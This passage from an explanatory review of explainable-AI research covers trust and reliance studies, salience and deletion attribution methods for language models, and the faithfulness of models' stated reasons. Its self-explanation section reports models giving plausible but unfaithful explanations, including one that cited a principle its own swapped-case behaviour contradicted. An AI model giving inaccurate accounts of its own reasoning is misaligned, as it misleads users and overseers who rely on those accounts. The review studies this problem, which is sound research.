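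Whenever an explanation fails to help, someone can say afterwards that it didn't make verification easy enough, so this argument can be tested only if researchers estimate the effort of checking in advance. Vasconcelos and colleagues varied that effort deliberately, which makes their experiments stronger evidence for the argument than a comparison of unrelated tasks. But they used mazes, where anyone can recognise the exit, and most text predictions have no equally obvious sign that they are correct.

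Some do come close. Suppose the bookseller wants to find reviews that give away the ending of a novel, and a classifier flags a 2,000-word review. If the screen highlights the sentence that names the murderer, the employee can confirm the label in a few seconds. The highlights would be much less useful for a review labelled free of spoilers, because she would still have to read all of it to be sure. So the display could help her catch false alarms but not missed spoilers, and an experiment on it should report the two separately.

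### Pooled results

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, suggest that the lack of benefit from explanations is not limited to a few studies. *A Meta-Analysis on the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) found that people performed better with explainable AI than without help. It found no effect of explanations compared with the AI's predictions alone, so the predictions seem to account for most of the improvement.

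*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Neither giving the AI's explanations nor showing its confidence made a significant difference to the second comparison.

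People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues' average is therefore less discouraging than it looks for tasks people do well, such as judging book reviews, but more discouraging for tasks they do poorly, such as spotting fake hotel reviews.

Both averages mix tasks, users and kinds of explanation, so they are weak evidence about LIME's word scores in particular. An average effect near zero could also combine a benefit on tasks where people can check the answer with harm on others. Both meta-analyses also pool performance, which can stay nearly the same while people catch far fewer errors, as the invented example shows.

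### Stated trust and reliance in three 2026 studies

Recent experiments have moved towards explanations from large language models, but several still measure trust without testing whether people accept wrong answers. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, compared highlighted words with short written explanations of why a product review was genuine or fake. They interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake reviews, then instructed ChatGPT to classify reviews and explain its answers using the cues those people had mentioned, such as contradictions or the tone of an advertisement.

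The highlights came from a separate classifier and a method called layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network to the words. In the main study, 166 online shoppers saw both the highlights and the written explanation for each of six reviews and said which was better on several criteria. On a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (written explanation much better), the average was 1.22 for trust and 1.31 for ease of understanding.

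Many participants found the highlights confusing, and some couldn't see why the system had picked those words. Naveed and colleagues point out that genuine and fake reviews use much the same vocabulary, so the words that influence a classifier may mean nothing to a shopper. Such highlights may look arbitrary even when they are faithful to the classifier. A few participants preferred them for speed, and others suggested adding short notes on why each word mattered.

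The written explanations are easier to check in one respect, because they can point to specific statements in the review. One noted that a reviewer had called the same product a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son. A shopper can find both statements in the review, which confirms that it contains something odd but doesn't prove that it is fake or that ChatGPT labelled it fake for that reason.

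The study measured stated trust but not reliance. ChatGPT had classified all six reviews correctly, so participants had no wrong predictions from it to reject. In the husky and wolf task, by contrast, every student judged a bad classifier. The researchers had also asked ChatGPT for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation", so it is unsurprising that people found the results convincing. The researchers did not test whether the explanations were faithful, and the study does not show whether an explanation of a wrong label would have been just as convincing.

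The ratings may not distinguish trust from general approval. The scores for trust and for help with the decision had a correlation of 0.96, so someone who liked an explanation tended to rate it highly on both.

In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) studied whether people trust a system more if they can correct it. In two of their experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 students, a simple classifier labelled textbook passages as history or computer science and highlighted the five words that contributed most to each label.

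One group only reviewed the classifier's output. A second corrected its labels and rated the relevance of its words, and a third could also choose better words. The researchers told the last two groups that the classifier would learn from their corrections, but it never changed, and it labeled 80% of the passages correctly in each of three rounds. The researchers had also built in some bad reasons by reversing the scores of three words, so that "hardware", for example, counted as evidence for history.

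The kind of feedback made no significant difference to stated trust. But in both experiments people's estimates of the classifier's accuracy rose from the first round to the last, even in the group that had no reason to think it was learning. The students in one experiment also came to see the highlighted words as more relevant. Warranted trust has to come from the classifier's trustworthiness, but the classifier was no better in the last round than in the first, so something else raised people's opinion of it.

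Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people may have adjusted their own ideas to fit the system's reasoning. That would be worrying, but the experiments can't show that the highlighted words caused it, because every group saw them. People may instead have grown used to the task. Schuff and colleagues found a similar upward drift when people rated randomly coloured words.

These experiments measured stated trust and estimated accuracy, and no participant had to rely on the classifier to make a decision. Participants also marked which labels were wrong, but the topics were obvious, and the researchers used the answers to exclude people who weren't paying attention.

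In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) measured both stated trust and behaviour. Their 34 participants, all with some programming experience, decided whether to accept each of nine proposed changes to a collection of Python programs. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o recommended accepting or rejecting each change. Every participant used three versions of the system, with three changes in each.

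| What participants saw | Stated trust (out of 5) | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 66.7% |
| Recommendation and review comments | 3.77 | 89.2% |
| Recommendation, comments and explanations attached to the code | 3.99 | 77.5% |

People said they trusted the system most when it gave the fullest explanations, but they agreed with it most when it gave only comments. A questionnaire alone would have been misleading about which version people were most likely to follow. The evidence for this difference between trust and agreement is limited, because the two versions with comments did not differ significantly on either measure after correction for multiple comparisons. A software error also made some code changes appear more often in one version than in another, so the changes themselves may have affected the results.

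Gao and colleagues suggest that detailed explanations gave developers more to question. One participant, for instance, thought the AI's argument contradicted its recommendation and rejected the recommendation. They add that such disagreement may be a sign of better-calibrated trust.

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the AI's recommendation always matched what the project's maintainers had decided, so by the study's own standard every disagreement was a mistake. Participants who saw the fullest explanations rejected 22.5% of the recommendations, compared with 10.8% for those who saw only comments. Because there were no wrong recommendations to accept, the experiment can measure under-reliance but not over-reliance. Gao and colleagues propose a larger study that includes flawed recommendations, which could show whether the extra questioning also catches errors.

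## Word-level explanations for large language models

LIME explains one number, the probability of a label. A large language model, such as the one that recommended code changes in the last experiment, writes a passage of text one token at a time, so there is no single number to explain. Its prompt (the text it receives) may be thousands of tokens long, and many commercial models return only text, without gradients or full probabilities.

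Suppose the bookseller asks such a model to read 30 customer reviews and advise whether to reorder the book. The prompt has 4,000 tokens. By default, LIME would send the model 5,000 altered copies, each missing half its words on average, for a total of roughly 10 million tokens. If the model's owner charges $2 per million tokens, one explanation would cost $20 and give her only a list of ten words from the 30 reviews.

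### Gradients for a chosen part of the output

*Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* describes a LIT module that explains whichever part of the output the user selects. LIT calculates how sensitive the selected tokens are to each earlier token, using the gradient norm or gradient times input. The earlier tokens include any part of the model's answer that precedes the selection, because a language model generates each token from everything before it. The user can also type an answer the model didn't give and see which parts of the prompt make it more likely.

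This takes only one run of the model, but it requires access to the model's gradients. The module therefore works with openly available models such as Gemma and Llama 2, but not with commercial models that return only text.

Thousands of separately coloured tokens would be hard to read, so the module adds up their scores over words, sentences, lines or paragraphs. In the paper's main example, a hypothetical developer is building a feature that recommends dishes from a menu. Her prompt contains three worked examples. In one, the customer dislikes onions and the analysis correctly identifies them in onion soup, but the recommendation is "You have to try it." When she tests the prompt on a customer who can't eat eggs, Gemma writes that quiche contains eggs but still recommends it.

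She selects the recommendation, and the map gives a high score to the analysis of the onion soup. That line is correct, but it leads her to the faulty recommendation just below it. She corrects the example, runs the model again and gets a suitable answer. The map was useful here, but rereading three short examples doesn't take long, and the developers didn't compare the two methods.

The Learning Interpretability Tool's tutorial *Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* shows that salience maps are only loosely connected to the quality of the answers. After the developer corrected the onion soup example, the answer improved but the map looked largely the same. When she moved some instructions elsewhere in the prompt, the map changed dramatically but the recommendation stayed similar. In a third case, a developer removed distracting symbols from an arithmetic problem. The map then concentrated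 on the right numbers, but the model still got the sum wrong.

The maps may still be faithful. The model may have relied on the onion soup example just as much after the correction, and given a better answer because the example was better. But a user can't judge an answer by whether its map looks sensible, or assume that a line with a high score contains the mistake.

*Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* says that most salience methods "do not causally predict model behavior" and treats them as a guide to what is likely to matter. It also warns that long segments can look more important than they are, because they cover more of the screen and their scores are sums. A 40-token sentence with 0.02 per token totals 0.8, while a four-token sentence with 0.15 per token totals 0.6, even though each of its tokens scores far higher. The developers report that this was not a major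 problem in the cases they tried, but they call that evidence anecdotal. A user can check whether a long sentence is as important as it looks by examining its individual tokens or deleting it.

### Deleting parts of the prompt

Deletion methods work on models that return only text. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adapts LIME and SHAP to generated text. Its framework, MExGen, removes parts of the prompt, runs the model on each altered copy, and converts the change in the output into a number.

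If the model supplies probabilities, the number can be the average log probability of the original answer:

S(x) = (1/ℓ) · Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

Here x is the full or altered prompt, y₁ to yₗ are the ℓ tokens of the original answer, and p is the probability the model gives each token, given x and the earlier tokens. The simplest way to score a sentence is to delete it and measure how much S falls. Suppose the answer is "Do not reorder", and deleting one review lowers the probability of "not" from 0.9 to 0.3 without affecting the other two tokens. The review's score is then (log 0.9 − log 0.3)/3, or about 0.37.

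If the model returns only text, MExGen compares the new answer with the original one. For example, it can measure how similar their embeddings are, or use a second language model to estimate how likely the original answer is given the new one.

C-LIME, MExGen's version of LIME, saves money by making only about five or ten copies for each part of the prompt it scores, and by starting with large parts and dividing only the most important ones. For the bookseller, it might score the 30 reviews with 300 copies, then split the top three into five sentences each and score the resulting 42 parts with 420 more. Because C-LIME removes only a few parts at a time, each copy is almost full length, so the 720 copies contain nearly 2.9 million tokens. The explanation costs about $6 instead of $20.

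These shortcuts can miss repeated evidence. If 12 reviews complain about the ending, removing two or three may not change the model's advice, because the others make the same complaint. All 12 may then score close to zero. LIME handles such repetition better because its neighbourhood is broader. If "Kindle" has a small effect in each of a dozen reviews, the reviews may all score too low for MExGen to examine their individual words.

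Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the scores by deleting the highest-scoring parts, up to 20% of the tokens, and measuring how much the output changed. Their methods did better than PartitionSHAP, the standard SHAP method for long text, in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. On questions answered by Llama-3-8B, C-LIME scored 56.4 and PartitionSHAP 38.5. A simpler method, deleting one part at a time, scored 54.9, so C-LIME's more elaborate calculation added little.

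*LLM Attribution Classes* documents a similar feature in Captum, a widely available explanation library. Captum can explain either the probability or the log probability of an answer, and offers LIME, Kernel SHAP and several other deletion methods. Its LIME and Kernel SHAP score each part of the prompt by its effect on the whole answer, so they can't show which part led to a particular word. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared Captum's LIME with C-LIME on a small summarisation model, using the same segments for both and giving Captum at least as many queries. C-LIME was clearly better at finding the segments that affected the output.

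### How the choice of number changes the question

A classifier's probability has an obvious meaning, but each way of turning text into a number measures something different. Suppose "Do not reorder" is followed by 27 more tokens giving reasons. The review that lowers the probability of "not" to 0.3 now scores only 0.037, because the same change is averaged over 30 tokens. Another review, which makes every token 10% less likely, scores 0.105. This is almost three times as high, even though the first review affects the decision and the second affects the wording of the whole answer.

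Comparing the text of the answers can also fail to capture the model's decision. In the invented example below, the model originally answers, "No. Readers found the plot slow and the ending weak."

| Part deleted | New answer | Fall in similarity | Fall in share of answers containing "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A review of the plot | "No. Readers disliked the ending." | 0.30 | 0 |
| The sales figures | "Yes. Readers found the plot slow and the ending weak, but it sells." | 0.10 | 0.80 |

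The review of the plot matters most when importance is measured by similarity, while only the sales figures matter when it is measured by the share of answers containing "no". Both rankings are right, but the bookseller probably wants the second one.

The choice also matters with real models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the rankings that six such numbers produced for a summarisation model, using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The log probability of the original summary had a correlation of only 0.43 to 0.58 with the other five numbers, which all came from comparing texts. Two of those five had a correlation of 0.95 with each other, so agreement between them would add little evidence.

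Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log probability when it is available, because explanations based on it did well whichever measure they used for the test. But when they showed explanations to 88 machine-learning practitioners, 57% thought those based on a text-similarity measure better explained how the model wrote the summary, and 35% chose those based on log probability. The practitioners saw only the highlighted text and the summary, so they were judging plausibility. The researchers acknowledge that the study measured people's perceptions and not necessarily fidelity.

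### Letting users choose the segments

*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an interactive tool of the same name. The user writes a test for the model's answer, such as whether it contains "no", and groups the words of the prompt into segments. CafGa removes segments at random, asks the model for ten answers to each altered prompt, and records the share that pass the test. Kernel SHAP then turns these shares into scores.

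Asking for ten answers per prompt is sensible because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, but it takes a lot of computation. The SHAP software allows up to 2,048 altered prompts plus two per segment, so a prompt with 20 segments could require 20,880 answers. CafGa requests fewer answers in its interactive mode to keep the wait reasonable.

In one example, GPT-4o mini correctly advises a customer who dislikes raw meat to avoid a restaurant that serves only steak tartare. The user first scores whole sentences. When she then separates phrases such as "signature and only dish", the explanation's score on a deletion test rises from 0.77 to 0.96. But she chose those phrases because she had already worked out which facts ought to matter. A phrase she didn't suspect would stay inside a larger segment and not get its own score.

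Ten people tried CafGa in the first part of a user study. The six with machine-learning experience rated its ease of use at 5.0 out of 7 on average, while the four novices rated it at 3.0. The novices still gave it 6.3 for helping them understand the model.

In the second part, four experts compared these participants' explanations with automatic ones from MExGen and PartitionSHAP. They chose the human-made explanation as the most helpful 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and PartitionSHAP's 8%. This is some evidence that people prefer segments chosen by a person, but there were only four judges. The result doesn't show that the human-made explanations were more faithful or led to better decisions.

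### The model's own stated reasons

Chatbot users will probably never see these maps. They can instead ask the model why it gave an answer, and it will produce a fluent explanation with almost no extra computation.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that such an explanation is faithful. The model generates it the same way as any other text, without access to information about how it made the prediction. Asking for an explanation may also change the answer. The paper questions the usual tests of faithfulness too, because they assume consistent behavior, but a language model may give different answers and reasons when run twice on the same prompt.

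Several studies have compared models' stated reasons with scores obtained by deleting parts of the text. Monteiro Paes and colleagues asked two models to rank the parts of an article by their importance to the summary they had written. Deleting the parts that MExGen ranked highest changed the summaries more than deleting the parts the models ranked highest. For DeepSeek-V3, MExGen's C-LIME method scored 12.7 on one dataset, while the model's own ranking scored 10.5. The scores were closer on the other dataset, at 14.1 and 13.5.

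In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) studied models that decide whether two database records, such as those for a Nikon D850 and a Nikon D750, describe the same thing. They asked three models to score the importance of each word or field and to propose a change that would reverse the decision. Across ten datasets, these explanations were often unstable and only weakly faithful. Established deletion methods, including one based on LIME, were much more reliable but required too much computation for routine use.

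Ellmer collects the features listed as important in the model's own explanations and uses them to choose which deletions to try first. Its results matched the quality of the deletion methods at as little as a tenth of the cost. Ellmer uses the model's explanations as hypotheses to test, much as PAIR advises users to do with a salience map.

Another approach is to train models to give better reasons. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses an attribution method to find the most influential word in a text, then trains the model to name that word in its explanation. A model trained this way could also learn the attribution method's mistakes.

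Stated reasons look better in tests of prediction. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

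gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The 18 models had gains of 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the others were stronger. This suggests that the explanations contain some information about the particular model as well as general knowledge about heart disease.

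However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let four men die by doing nothing or swerve and kill four women. It chose to do nothing, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Someone who believed its plausible but unfaithful explanation would have predicted that it would do nothing again.

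*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared stated reasons with MExGen's scores on the same predictions. Three models answered a question about a Wikipedia passage, and GPT-5 mini predicted how each would answer another question about that passage. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to GPT-5 mini's accuracy.

| Explanation of the first answer | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
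|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Reason stated after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Showing a whole sentence helped a lot, but single words were almost useless. GPT-4o mini's more fluent rewrite of MExGen's evidence produced a gain of only about two points, so an explanation that is easier to read can be much less informative.

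The success of step-by-step reasoning is harder to interpret. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when GPT-5 mini predicted Llama's answers, but it also added an average of 18.2 points when GPT-5 mini predicted the other two models' answers. Much of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage that would help anyone answer the questions, and only some came from information about Llama's own behavior.

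The results for stated reasons conflict partly because the tests measure different things. An explanation scores well on a deletion test if it identifies the parts of the prompt that affect this answer, and on a prediction test if it reveals a general rule or useful facts about the subject. Deletion is better for a user who wants to know which review led to the advice not to reorder. If she wants to know what the model would advise about a similar book, its stated reasoning may help more, but she should try some similar books before relying on it.

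### Trust in cited answers

Many AI search systems show sources instead of reasons. They use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system finds relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them. A source lets the user check a claim, which is what Fok and Weld think a useful explanation should do. But the source doesn't show how the model reached the claim, and the model may have relied on what it learned in training rather than on the document it cites.

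Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, tested whether such information directs trust towards better answers. They showed 21 online workers pairs of answers to 30 questions. One answer in each pair used relevant passages that covered the question well, while the other used less relevant passages or only the model's memory. Participants said which answer they trusted more, then judged the same pair again with one of three additions: supporting passages, links from individual statements to sources, or a note on missing aspects of the topic.

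Participants trusted the better answer more in 165 of 300 comparisons with the additions, compared with 84 of 300 without them. Even with the additions, they failed to favour the better answer in 45% of comparisons. Their comments suggest that some people preferred a worse answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice, and that others relied on what they already knew. Participants valued sources for factual questions but often dismissed them for matters of opinion, such as which Marvel film is best.

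The additions were always truthful, and those for poor answers included a warning that the answer had no traceable source or covered only one aspect of the topic. Real systems seldom give such warnings, and Łajewska and Balog note that generated answers often contain unsupported claims or incorrect citations. The experiment therefore shows that a truthful warning can help, but it doesn't show how people respond to a convincing citation that doesn't support the claim.

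Judging each pair twice may also have caused part of the change, since no control group judged the pairs twice without the additions. The result depends heavily on a few people, because six of the 21 workers completed every set of questions and supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons. The experiment also measured stated trust and did not ask anyone to act on an answer.

### Earlier findings and newer models

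Some findings from small classifiers have held up in tests on larger models. Hase and Bansal found no clear evidence that LIME's word scores helped people predict a text classifier's output, and Hong and Roth found almost no benefit from single words with models of seven or eight billion parameters. Hong and Roth used GPT-5 mini in place of human participants, though, and people might use the words differently. Researchers have run deletion tests on models as large as DeepSeek-V3. Mayne and colleagues tested some of the leading models of the time, but they studied the models' stated reasons, not word scores.

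The planted-shortcut results are harder to extend to large language models, because the gradient norm did far better on BERT than on an LSTM in Bastings and colleagues' tests. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* cites their work when it describes the gradient norm as a good default, but its own case studies with Gemma don't include a planted shortcut. Given the large difference between BERT and the LSTM, the method needs a new test on Gemma.

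The studies of MExGen, CafGa and cited answers also do not show whether Bansal and colleagues' results on reliance apply to generated text. Participants said which explanation or answer they preferred or trusted, but none of the studies gave them a mixture of right and wrong answers and recorded which they accepted.

Practitioners can now run a planted-shortcut test more easily, because a language model follows instructions without retraining. The bookseller's practitioner could add a line such as "If any review mentions whales, advise against reordering" to the prompt, include one review that mentions them, and confirm that removing the line changes the advice. If the map doesn't highlight both the instruction and the review, she has reason to be wary of its other highlights.
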